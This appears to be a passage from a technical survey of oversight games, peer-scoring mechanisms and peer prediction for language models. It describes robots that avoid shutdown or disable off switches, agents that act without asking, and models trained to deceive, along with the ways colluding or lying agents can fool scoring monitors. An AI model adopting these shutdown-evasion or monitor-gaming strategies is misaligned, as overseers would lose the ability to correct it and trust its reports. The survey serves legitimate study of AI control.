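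In both games, the human can also learn from a request for approval. When the AI asks only about type B code, she can infer from a request that the code is type B. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong if she doesn't make this inference. A warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket will collapse if the robot makes a fast grasp, but the operator cannot see this. A fast grasp is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the shelf is bad, so she expects the grasp to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 on average and would approve it.

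For Tong's robot, asking carries a penalty of 100. The robot expects approval, so it doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. If the robot and the operator both understand a request as a warning, the operator halts the grasp and asking becomes worthwhile. This robot can only act or ask, whereas the one in the original off-switch game could also switch itself off.

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, offer a different kind of condition, for interactions that last many rounds. They assume that deferring lowers the AI's payoff and that the game has a *potential*, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. Under these assumptions, if the AI gains by acting more autonomously, the human cannot be made worse off by it. They treat the assumptions as specifications for designers of the oversight system. The assumptions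 are hard to meet because a potential already ties the two players' incentives closely together. The simplest way to get one is to give both players the same payoff, which designers don't know how to guarantee.

### A bug in the AI's model of people

The robots in these examples all have a correct description of what the human might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if a programmer makes a mistake in that description. The off-switch game is based on CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), in which the human and the robot share a payoff that depends on a number θ, which only the human knows.

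In Carey's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, the robot has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever it learns about θ. If the human objects, the robot treats the objection as evidence that θ is 1, which makes the risky action look even better to it.

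In 5 per cent of cases, a faulty robot meets θ = 1 and loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the human cannot expect a net gain whatever instructions she gives. An off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because the robot assigns zero probability to the risky action being harmful and so has no reason to obey.

Carey then tries several repairs:

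- **Forced shutdown.** If the robot's code makes it obey shutdown orders, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. Her average payoff is then 0.9. This fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** Every robot now seeks shutdown, including those without the error, so none does any useful work.
- **Compensation for shutting down.** The robot receives what it would have earned by continuing. It accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch costs it something, but avoids the switch if doing so brings even a trivial benefit.

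Monitoring can miss such errors too. Suppose a robot's model treats "shut down" and "carry on" as the same action, and the robot always carries on when it chooses that action. Its predictions of the human's instructions will look perfect, yet it will never shut down. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify and that works even if the prior or reward function is wrong.

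### The cost of asking

Tong's example penalized the robot for asking, but the original theorem assumes no such penalty. Garber and colleagues keep this assumption and credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing that the main results need it. With a penalty, the robot asks only if the penalty is smaller than its incentive to defer, which is 0.5 in the hotel case with a perfectly reliable Alice. Users may want this from an assistant, since few would want to approve every minor step. But oversight then depends on the robot's estimate of the harm it might do, and Carey's faulty robot estimates that harm as zero.

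Freedman and Gleave also dropped the assumption that the game has only one round. If there are later rounds, a robot that shuts down loses the chance to propose something better. A robot whose first plan was bad may reasonably expect its next one to be good, and so prefer to stay on when the human tells it to shut down. Giving her a third answer, "not that, but stay on", can resolve this conflict. If she still chooses shutdown, a robot that trusts her judgement can infer that she expects nothing good from its other plans either.

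For an AI to defer, the human must also be the best source of the information it needs. *The Veto Variable* (2026) highlights this condition, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also noted. If an AI can get the same information another way, it may prefer to disable its off switch, get the information, and only then decide.

### Several agents with one overseer

An agent that would defer on its own may stop deferring when other agents are involved. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) first derives a rule for a single agent with a Gaussian belief and a noisily rational human. The agent defers exactly when the absolute value of its belief's mean is at most σ²/(2β), where σ² is the belief's variance and β measures how error-prone the human is.

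They then consider two agents that each control an advertising campaign under the same manager. Each agent believes its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so each agent would defer if the other were off. But if both campaigns run, they split a fixed budget 40/60, and the joint payoff is the weighted average of their separate values.

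Asking now carries an extra risk, because the manager might run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Each agent can prevent this by launching its own campaign first. The only equilibrium without randomisation is for both to launch without asking. If the payoffs were additive, agents that defer alone would also defer together, however many there were. Agrawal and colleagues find that even small departures from additivity can mean that agents that defer alone no longer defer together.

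### Ranking deference first

All these failures arise because the robot defers only as a means to a better outcome. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), makes deference an objective in its own right. The agent has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. wait for human approval
2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid irreversible effects
5. do the task

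The ranking is *lexical*, like alphabetical order in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Nayebi produces it with weights α₁ to α₅. Waiting scores +1 on the first objective, while acting without approval or switching itself off scores −1, so an agent that doesn't wait loses 2α₁. The most it could gain in return is 2α₃ from truthfulness, α₄ from avoiding irreversible effects and 2*B*α₅ from the task, where *B* is the largest possible size of the task payoff. Waiting is therefore optimal if

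2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2*B*α₅

With *B* = 1, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy this, since 20 is more than 19. The inequality doesn't depend on the agent's belief about *U* or the human's error rate, so the agent defers in the hotel case however confident it is, and in both of Garber and colleagues' games whatever each side knows. The sign error in the task payoff in Carey's example would no longer make the agent bypass the human.

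In the File Deletion Game, an agent that defers this consistently would earn a payoff of 1 instead of 7/4 unless it could tell the human which code it had written. It would also ask for approval before every action, even when the human's time was worth more than the answer.

The design also needs a limit on the task payoff, because a large enough payoff could outweigh any finite weights. Benavoli and colleagues propose removing this requirement by giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no task payoff could compensate for disobeying one.

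Nayebi proves that being deferential doesn't make an agent beneficial, or the reverse. The proof that people benefit on average assumes that shutdown is harmless on average and that a vigilant human switches the agent off whenever, given what she knows, she expects its action to be worse than shutdown. Human error therefore no longer affects whether the agent asks, but it still affects whether asking does any good, since a person who approves everything gets no protection from this design.

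The agent must also have learned its objectives accurately. For a single decision, Nayebi bounds the probability of a safety failure by a constant times the combined error in learning and planning. With the weights above, the constant is 3.2 if every irreversible action incurs at least half the maximum penalty. To keep the bound below 1 per cent, the combined error would have to be about 0.003 or less, on a scale where deference alone has a weight of 10. A sign error in the deference objective would far exceed that limit. Nayebi says that the design is not a ready-made solution for current language models and leaves methods for learning the objectives to future work.

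The guarantee for many rounds is much more restrictive. Nayebi requires each safety margin to exceed 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where *M* is the largest payoff possible in one round and the *discount factor* γ is the weight the agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to the current one. The smallest margin is always less than α₄, and the required gaps between the weights make *M* greater than 4.5α₄, so 9γ/(1 − γ) < 1 and γ must be below 0.1. The theorem therefore covers only agents that give the next round's payoff less than a tenth of the weight they give the current one, which excludes almost any agent that plans ahead. Even for those agents, the bound on failure multiplies the error by a factor that grows more than tenfold with each added round and exceeds one billion over ten rounds.

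## Can agents discipline one another if the designer has their beliefs wrong?

The off-switch designs need a person who can judge what an agent proposes. When nobody can, a designer may still have a second agent that knows something about the first, and she can reward each agent based on what the other reports. Economists worked out the theory of such rewards for auctions in the 1980s, and Bergemann and colleagues have adapted it to AI agents. In theory, these rewards can get the agents to follow almost any plan they are able to carry out.

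### Paying for honest probabilities

A *scoring rule* pays a forecaster based on the probabilities she announced and what then happened. It is *proper* if announcing the probabilities she actually believes maximizes her expected payment, and *strictly proper* if every other announcement gives her a lower expected payment.

The quadratic score is a standard example. A forecaster who announces the probabilities *q* and then sees outcome ω receives 2*q*(ω) − ‖*q*‖², where ‖*q*‖² is the sum of the squares of the announced probabilities. If her true probabilities are *p*, she expects

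‖*p*‖² − ‖*p* − *q*‖²

Her announcement affects only the second term, the squared distance between what she believes and what she announces. If she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of rain, she expects 0.58 if she announces 70 per cent and 0.50 if she announces 90 per cent.

Someone who pays a forecaster for the probability she announces doesn't need to know her belief in advance. The mechanisms below lack this advantage because their agents announce a type instead of a probability.

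### Side bets between bidders

Suppose two bidders each value an object at either 10 or 4, with both values equally likely. Each thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other has the same value as she does. The seller asks for their values and sells to the bidder who reports the higher one, at the price she reported, tossing a coin if they tie. A high bidder who reports 4 wins with probability 1/6, since her rival must be low and she must win the toss. Winning at that price gains her 6, so lying gains her 1 on average, while reporting honestly gains her nothing.

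The seller can remove this temptation with a side bet. Anyone who reports a low value receives 2 if the rival also reports low, and pays 4 if the rival reports high. A bidder whose value is low expects (2/3) × 2 − (1/3) × 4 = 0, so she breaks even on the bet on average. A bidder whose value is high but who reports low expects (1/3) × 2 − (2/3) × 4 = −2, a loss larger than her gain from the lie. Both bidders therefore report honestly, and the seller collects the higher value every time, which averages 8, compared with 6 in a second-price auction.

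Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out when a seller can earn as much this way as if she could see every bidder's value. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017), in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction*, state the condition for finitely many types: no type's belief about the other bidders may be a weighted average of the beliefs of that bidder's other types. If a type's belief were such an average, it would expect to lose money on any bet that all those other types expected to lose money on, so the seller could not offer a bet on which only this type expected to break even and the others expected to lose.

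The same method works for taxes, regulation, bargaining and public goods, so it seems to make private information worthless to its holder. Economists found this hard to believe, and Crémer and McLean themselves suspected that their result was "counterfactual", as Ollár and Penta (2025) recall in *Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions*.

An honest low bidder in the example expects exactly zero, so a small disagreement with the seller can keep her away. If she puts the chance of a low rival at 0.6 instead of 0.667, she expects to lose 0.4 and doesn't take part. The bets also grow as the correlation between the bidders' values weakens. If the chance of matching values is 51 per cent, the smallest bet that deters lying pays about 36 if won and costs about 37 if lost, for an object that the low bidder values at 4. *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004)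 reviews work showing that full extraction then fails if bidders dislike risk, have limited funds or can collude.

### Peer scoring for AI agents

Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards cost the designer nothing and can be as large as she likes. Each agent reports its type. The designer has a list giving each type's belief about its peers, and the mechanism treats the belief listed for the reported type as the agent's forecast of what its peers will report. The agent's reward then consists of:

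- the quadratic score of that forecast, multiplied by a scale Λ;
- minus the payoff that an agent of the reported type would get from the planned actions, which cancels the agent's own preferences;
- a penalty of minus infinity, in place of everything else, if the actions depart from the plan or a report is not on the list.

The proof is short. Disobedience costs an agent everything, so only a false report followed by obedience could pay. Such a report lowers the expected score by at least Λδ, where δ is the smallest squared distance between two types' listed beliefs. It gains the agent at most *M*, the largest difference between two types' payoffs from the same planned actions. Honesty is therefore optimal whenever

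Λ ≥ *M*/δ

This result, Proposition 7, covers any plan the agents can carry out, provided there are at least two agents and no two types of the same agent have the same listed belief. Honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium here, so it depends on what the agents believe about each other.

This condition is weaker than the one for auctions, where honest bidders must also expect a particular payment. According to *Elicitability* (2025), Crémer and McLean decided not to use a quadratic score because it gives the seller little control over these expected payments. A designer whose rewards are free doesn't need that control.

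The proposition also doesn't need a common prior, but dropping it makes the designer's list harder to write. If everyone shared a prior, she could estimate each type's belief from how often the types occur together. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) shows that a seller who doesn't know the exact distribution of bidders' values can use a modest number of samples instead. Without a common prior, the designer can learn from samples how the peers behave, but not how the agent thinks they behave, which is what the score depends on. In peer prediction, a related method already tested on language models, an expert model supplies the probabilities instead.

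The infinite penalty is also fragile because it falls on every agent if any one of them departs from the plan. If an agent sees even a tiny chance that a peer will slip up, its expected payoff is minus infinity whatever it does, so it gains nothing by being honest. A large finite fine avoids this problem because an agent's own disobedience would still make the fine more likely.

### An agent with the wrong belief

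Bergemann and colleagues illustrate the proposition with two agents and a state of the world that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In state 1, both agents are of type H. In state 0, one is H and the other is L, with each arrangement equally likely. The human gets a payoff of 1 if both agents' actions match the state, and 0 otherwise. Each agent always prefers action 1. The plan is for both to take action 1 if both report H, and action 0 otherwise.

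An H-type believes its peer has a 2/3 chance of being H, and an L-type is certain that its peer is H. With these beliefs, the quadratic score gives the following rewards before scaling.

| Agent's report | Peer reports H | Peer reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

An H-type expects (2/3) × 7/9 + (1/3) × 1/9 = 5/9 from telling the truth and (2/3) × 1 − (1/3) × 1 = 1/3 from claiming to be L. An L-type expects 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from claiming to be H. Since both types have the same preferences, *M* is zero and any positive Λ is enough. The human gets her maximum payoff of 1.

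Suppose the designer is wrong about the H-type's belief, and the H-type actually puts probability *p* on its peer being H. The H-type then expects 1/9 + 2*p*/3 from reporting H and 2*p* − 1 from reporting L.

| H-type's true belief that its peer is H | Expected score for reporting H | Expected score for reporting L |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3, as the designer assumes | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
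| 5/6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

When an H-type agent's belief is above 5/6, the score that was meant to make it honest rewards it for claiming to be L. The threshold is halfway between the two listed beliefs, 2/3 for H and 1 for L, because an agent maximises its quadratic score by claiming the type whose listed belief is closest to its own. The agent with a belief of 0.9 lies because the mechanism treats a report of H as a forecast of 2/3. If it had reported 0.9 directly, the score would have rewarded it for honesty.

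The guarantee in this example tolerates a fairly large error, up to 1/6, but fails abruptly beyond that. Just past the threshold, the agent gains almost nothing by lying, but if its peer stays honest, the lie cuts the human's payoff from 1 to 1/2. She could get 1/2 without consulting either agent by always ordering action 0.

Even correct beliefs don't make honesty the only equilibrium. Suppose one agent always claims L and the other always claims H, whatever their types. Switching would lower the first agent's score from 1 to 7/9 and the second's from 1/9 to −1, so this is also an equilibrium, and the human again gets 1/2. Bergemann and colleagues leave the problem of ruling out unwanted equilibria to future work. Two agents could also collude if they could commit themselves before learning their types. They would agree to always claim H, which would raise each one's average score from 2/3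 to 7/9.

### Why larger stakes do not help

A designer who worries about errors in her list might simply raise Λ. This works up to a point. Let *D* be the gap between the probabilities that types H and L put on their peer being H, and suppose that lying about its type would gain an H-type *M* apart from the score. If its belief has drifted a distance *e* from its listed value toward L's, it still prefers the truth as long as

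*e* ≤ *D*/2 − *M*/(4Λ*D*)

With *D* = 1/3 as in the example, but with *M* = 1, the largest error that honesty can survive is as follows.

| Reward scale Λ | Largest error tolerated |
|---|---|
| 4.5, the minimum for Proposition 7 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.083 |
| 45 | 0.150 |
| unlimited | 0.167 |

At the minimum scale of the score, any drift in an agent's belief toward the other type's belief breaks the guarantee. A larger scale helps the score outweigh the agent's other motives, but it cannot raise the tolerated drift above half the gap between the two beliefs, because beyond that point lying earns a higher expected score.

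The problem is worse when types have similar beliefs, because the minimum scale, *M*/(2*D*²), grows as the inverse square of the gap *D* between them. For *M* = 1, a gap of 0.01 requires a scale of 5,000, and a gap of 0.001 requires 500,000. Suppose the gap is 0.01 and the agent's belief differs from what the designer assumed by 0.02, in the direction of the other type's belief. The agent's score is then higher for lying than for telling the truth, by 3 at a scale of 5,000 and by 30 at a scale of 50,000.

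If rewards are limited, this method cannot separate some types. With Λ capped at 100*M*, the designer can count on honesty only between types whose probabilities differ by at least 0.07. Such gaps are hard to maintain in a long list of types. When an agent has one peer that is either H or L, its belief is a single number between 0 and 1, so any list of 101 types must include two whose beliefs are within 0.01 of each other. More peers, or more kinds of peer, leave more room to keep the types' beliefs apart.

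Results on auctions support the same conclusion. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) proves that a seller who is uncertain about bidders' beliefs can still extract the full surplus if the uncertainty is small enough and the seller builds it into the design. How small it must be depends on how far apart the beliefs of different bidder types are, so an AI developer would have to measure both the uncertainty and that distance.

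### Types that share a belief

No score can distinguish two types of agent that have the same beliefs about their peers. Neeman argues that full extraction relies on an unstated assumption that beliefs determine preferences, so that anyone who knew an agent's beliefs about the others could work out what it wanted.

Neeman shows what happens when people with the same belief can value a good differently. In his model, two people decide whether to pay for a public good, which is worth 1 to H-types and 0 to L-types. With only these two types and correlated beliefs, side bets reveal each person's type. Neeman then adds a third type that values the good at 0 but has the same belief as an H-type. Both would choose the same bets, so the bets can't distinguish them. When both people hold that belief, each can claim not to want the good and leave the other to pay. The loss shrinks to zero as the third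 type becomes rarer, if the designer knows how common it is and adjusts the mechanism. In a larger version of the model, however, the probability that people provide the good voluntarily falls toward zero as their number grows.

In an AI equivalent, two copies of a language model could have the same information about their peers even though fine-tuning had made one inclined to overspend. Proposition 7 excludes this case by assuming that every type on the list has a different belief. This assumption is substantial without a common prior. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, point out that in the space of all possible types without a common prior, every belief about the others occurs together with every preference.

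Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo, in *Assessing the Robustness of Cremer-McLean with Automated Mechanism Design*, measured how fast the side bets lose their value. They rebuilt the auction for a single buyer, using a scoring rule on an outside signal correlated with the buyer's value. They then let the buyer hold the same belief about that signal at several different values. As the number of values per belief grew, the seller's highest possible revenue fell quickly toward what she could earn from a simple sale with a minimum price. They think this helps explain why sellers rarely, if ever, use Crémer and McLean's mechanism.

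### Is full extraction typical or exceptional?

Economists disagree about whether it is rare or normal for types to share a belief. They call a property *generic* if almost every model in some set has it. Their answers differ because they use different sets and different meanings of "almost every".

Crémer and McLean fixed the number of types in advance. If we then draw each type's belief at random, the probability that two types have the same belief is zero. If the other bidders have enough types, the seller can extract the full surplus for almost all beliefs.

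Heifetz and Neeman object that there is no natural limit on the number of types. They also argue that a seller who finds two models plausible should allow for a mixture of them. A mixture contains the types of both models, so mixing two models with two types per bidder can give four types per bidder, which a fixed number of types rules out. If one of the two models has a pair of types with the same belief and different values, so does every mixture that gives that model any weight, however small, and full extraction is impossible in all of these mixtures. Models that allow full extraction are therefore a negligible part of any set of models that is closed under mixing and contains at least one model with such a pair. Barelli (2009), in *On the genericity of full surplus extraction in mechanism design*, reached the same conclusion without mixtures, but Chen and Xiong (2011), in *The genericity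 of beliefs-determine-preferences models revisited*, found difficulties in that argument and came to the opposite conclusion.

Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, also allow any number of types but instead ask how close a given model is to one that allows full extraction. Gizatulina and Hellwig summarise the proof. Every model is close to one with finitely many types, which is in turn close to one that allows full extraction. If the seller slightly lowers every payment in the mechanism for this last model, the mechanism still collects nearly all the surplus, on average, in every model sufficiently close to it. Every model is therefore close to one that allows nearly full extraction, and small changes to that model preserve this property.

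Both sides can be right, because a set can come close to every point and still be tiny. If we cover each fraction between 0 and 1 with a small enough interval, the intervals come arbitrarily close to every number in that range but cover at most a thousandth of it. Heifetz and Neeman acknowledge that models in which agents' beliefs determine their preferences come close to every model, and so do models in which beliefs don't.

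Chen and Xiong's result is less useful for safety than for revenue. Their seller can exclude bidders who don't fit the model, and she loses little because such bidders are rare. A safety mechanism that fails only for rare types would also do well on average, but those types might be the dangerous ones. Gizatulina and Hellwig require the mechanism to work for each type separately, without excluding anyone, and still find that nearly full surplus extraction is generic.

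They nevertheless agree with Heifetz and Neeman that it is unlikely in the real world, explaining that a designer will seldom know participants' beliefs precisely enough to exploit them. This problem matters more to an AI developer than the dispute over genericity, which concerns whether a suitable mechanism exists for a model the designer already knows. Heifetz and Neeman conjecture that a mechanism built for a slightly wrong model can lose much of the surplus. In their example, a seller who charges bidders exactly what she thinks the object is worth to them loses every bidder whose value is even slightly lower.

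### Relying on less knowledge of beliefs

Bergemann and colleagues present Proposition 7 as a benchmark and say that it might motivate more robust mechanisms that depend less on the fine details of what agents believe about one another. They also want mechanisms that don't require agents to be too good at optimising or reasoning strategically.

Ollár and Penta show how a designer can rely on less information about agents' beliefs. Suppose each agent's type is a single number, and the designer knows only what each type expects the average of its peers' types to be. An agent's report then implies a prediction of that average, and the designer can score the agent on the prediction's squared error. If different types expect different averages, honesty gives the best expected score for every belief with the right mean. Errors about the rest of the belief therefore do no harm, but an error about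 the mean still can.

This kind of knowledge is provably enough to implement any allocation rule, as long as the expected value changes everywhere with the agent's own type. The designer usually has to leave the agents some of the surplus, but less as she learns more about their beliefs. A seller would lose revenue by giving up this surplus, but a designer who can create rewards without using any resources would lose nothing.

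## Does honesty survive when AI models and people have different priors?

The reward scheme of Bergemann and colleagues relies on the designer's list of agents' probabilistic beliefs about their peers. *Peer prediction*, a method for collecting opinions that nobody can check, gets these beliefs from another participant instead. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted peer prediction to language models for questions where no trusted judge can mark the answers.

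### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question. One or more other models, the *experts*, predict what the participants will write. The algorithm takes the participants in pairs, treating one as the source and the other as the target. Each expert gives the probability of the target's answer twice, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. The source then earns

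log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

This is positive if the source's answer made the target's easier to predict. The expert's reward is the sum of the two logarithms, which is a proper scoring rule, so the expert does best by reporting its real probabilities. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and everyone has the same prior. Each participant favours A with probability 2/3. A peer favours A with probability 0.8 if the participant favours A, and 0.4 if the participant favours B. The source's score is then as follows.

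| Source's answer | Target answers A | Target answers B |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.18 | −0.51 |
| B | −0.51 | +0.59 |

Participants do better by being honest, whether they favour A or B. One who favours A expects a payoff of 0.04 from saying A and −0.29 from saying B. One who favours B expects 0.15 from saying B and −0.23 from saying A.

Theorem 1 of Qiu and colleagues extends this to any finite set of answers and any number of participants. If all participants and experts share a prior, honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, even if the designer doesn't know the prior. The proof uses *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. An honest participant's average score equals the mutual information between its answer and its peers' answers, which it can't increase by altering its own answer.

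"Honest" here means giving the answer one privately favours. A model that gives a false answer it believes is honest in this sense, and if its peers share the mistake, the score rewards them all.

### When the expert doesn't know about a misconception

Suppose the source is a strong model that identifies A as a popular mistake. It favours B but assigns probability 0.9 to a peer answering A. The expert is a weaker model that still has the prior above, so when it receives the answer B, it assigns a probability of only 0.4 to a peer answering A. The source's expected payoff is −0.40 for answering B and +0.11 for answering A.

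Lying becomes the source's better strategy once it assigns a probability of more than about 61 per cent to its peer saying A. If the expert had known how common the mistake was, it would have predicted A even after hearing B, and honesty would again have been the best strategy. Their different priors therefore lead the source to hide what it knows in the case where an overseer would most want to hear it.

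### Averaging over many priors

Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method. Their Theorem 2 replaces it with a population of priors, from which each participant and each expert independently draws one. The algorithm averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. With probability at least 1 − δ, no agent can then gain more than ε on average by lying, as long as the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

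(16(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε) × log((*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε + |𝒜|/δ)

Here |𝒜| is the number of possible answers. *I*₀ limits how much one participant's answer can change the probability of another's, and *L*₀ limits how far two agents' probabilities for the same answer can differ. Both are on a logarithmic scale, so a value of 1 allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of up to about 2.7.

With *I*₀ + *L*₀ = 2, a tolerance of 0.1, four possible answers and a failure probability of 0.05, this comes to 320 × log 100, or about 1,474 participants and as many experts. The algorithm runs a round for every pair of participants with every expert, so it would need about 3.2 billion rounds for a single question. The training experiment below used four participants and one expert.

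The requirement can easily be larger. Qiu and colleagues mention free text of up to about 1,000 characters as a possible answer set, which raises the figure to about 1.6 million if the other numbers stay the same. A tolerance of 0.1 is also loose, because an honest participant in the example above earns only 0.08 on average. With four answers, reducing the tolerance to 0.01 raises the requirement to about 18,000 of each. The proof also contains a term with ε² where the theorem has ε. If ε² is correct throughout, a tolerance of 0.1 would already require about 18,000 of each.

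The tolerance is an average over all the answers an agent might favour, so the theorem would still hold if an agent could gain as much as 1 by lying about an answer it favours one time in ten. The misconception problem could therefore still occur when the theorem holds, if such cases are rare enough.

Theorem 2 also requires participants and experts to come from the same population. If the participants are AI models and the experts are people, a larger pool of experts doesn't help, because averaging over more people only gives a more precise estimate of what people believe.

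Even in a pool of only AI models, the models may be far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are substantially more correlated when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities rise. If the priors of 1,474 experts had a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average would be about as precise as that of ten independent experts.

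Shared errors are hard to notice because two models can agree and both be wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) addresses this by pairing each claim with its logical complement. Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Peer prediction has no such check because it compares answers only with other answers.

### Tests on language models

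Qiu and colleagues first tested whether training on the scores could repair a dishonest model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To produce the training signal, they used four copies of the 8B model as participants and instructed one to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, with 0.135 billion parameters. They then trained the dishonest model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score.

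This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than having a model rate the answers directly, even when that model had 7 billion parameters. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 covering 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

This is encouraging evidence that a weak model can provide a useful training signal, but it only partly tests the theorem. Three of the four participants were honest, and the fourth lied because of its instructions. The researchers also fixed the training pairs in advance. The experiment therefore doesn't show what participants would do if they could keep adapting to the scores.

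In a second set of tests, Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model. Peer prediction separated the two better when the participants were much larger than the expert, including when they were more than 100 times its size. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. The researchers suggest that an expert that cannot solve the problem must rely on the source's answer, so a misleading answer harms the expert's prediction more and earns a lower score.

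The advantage disappears with larger experts. In a test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the scores correlated with answer correctness as follows:

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
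| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues explain that even good scores correlate weakly with a right-or-wrong outcome, and that the correlation rises to 0.50 when they average by subject. But this doesn't explain the negative correlations with the 7B expert, where peer prediction tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. The researchers recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, which assumes that the best expert on those questions will also be the best on harder ones.

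The evidence on different priors is indirect. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that priors differ less in science and mathematics, which would fit their theory, although those subjects differ from the humanities in many other ways. Combining several experts also identified dishonest participants better than the best single expert did, as Theorem 2 would predict.

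Qiu and colleagues then varied how many of the four participants were deceptive. With a 7B expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower, but two or three deceptive participants scored higher. A 0.36B expert was more robust. Even with three deceptive participants, a participant generally scored better by being honest than by lying if the others' answers stayed the same. The deceptive participants hadn't planned their lies together, and Qiu and colleagues say their theorems do not cover collusion.

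### Equilibria without honest answers

Peer prediction has equilibria besides honesty. In an *uninformative equilibrium*, reports don't depend on what the participants know. In the earlier example, everyone could always say A. The experts would then predict A with certainty, and each participant would score zero whatever it said, so nobody would gain by changing.

According to Theorem 1, honesty gives every agent at least as high a score as any other equilibrium. The proof establishes this only for participants, who score 0.08 on average when they are honest and zero when they always say A. It doesn't hold for experts, who score −1.19 when participants are honest but zero, the highest score they can get, when everyone says A. Qiu and colleagues suggest training the experts on these scores as well in a future where even weak models cannot be trusted. The experts would then do best if the participants'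 answers gave them no information.

In a *relabelled equilibrium*, everyone who favours A says B, and everyone who favours B says A. If the experts account for this, the answers carry exactly as much information as honest ones, so every participant again earns 0.08. Reworking an answer cannot increase mutual information, but a one-to-one swap preserves it, so a consistent code scores as well as the truth. In the experiments, the expert received three earlier questions with both participants' answers, which might be enough for a capable expert to learn that both were lying in the same way. That could be why the 7B expert rewarded deception once it was common.

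*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) uses a simpler test of shared information, asking a model whether two responses come from the same source, such as a document. The score is the share of real pairs the model recognises, plus the share of shuffled pairs it rejects, minus 1. Whatever its peers do, an agent cannot raise its expected score by altering its own response. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy when the only alternatives are such alterations, although relabelling the response can score equally well.

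The guarantee can fail if agents add shared information that helps nobody. For example, if two models each began their summary with the document's word count, the summaries would be easy to match but no better. Under the attacks that Robertson and Koyejo tried, their score ranked faithful responses above problematic ones 70 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 54 to 67 per cent for model judges and 50 per cent for chance.

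Directly rewarding agreement makes uninformative answers more attractive. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for matching the majority of their own answers. A 3B model trained on science questions improved at first, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output. Only models with extra training in mathematics kept improving.

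Agreement across different models is sometimes a safer training signal than a model's own majority answer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a small model gained 4.5 percentage points on one test when trained on other models' consensus, but 1.5 when trained on its own majority answer. For a 7B model on a mathematics test, training on the consensus gave about 81 per cent of the gain from true labels, but training on the model's own majority answer gave slightly more. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is unsettled when such training works.

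### A test on people

Gao, Mao and colleagues ran a peer prediction game in which the shared prior was common knowledge (*Trick or Treat*, 2014). They recruited workers online and told them a Halloween story. In the story, a house gives out M&M's and gummy bears. It is equally likely to be type A, where 20 per cent of the sweets are M&M's, or type B, where 70 per cent are. Each player secretly receives one sweet from the same house and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each player based on that player's report and the others'.

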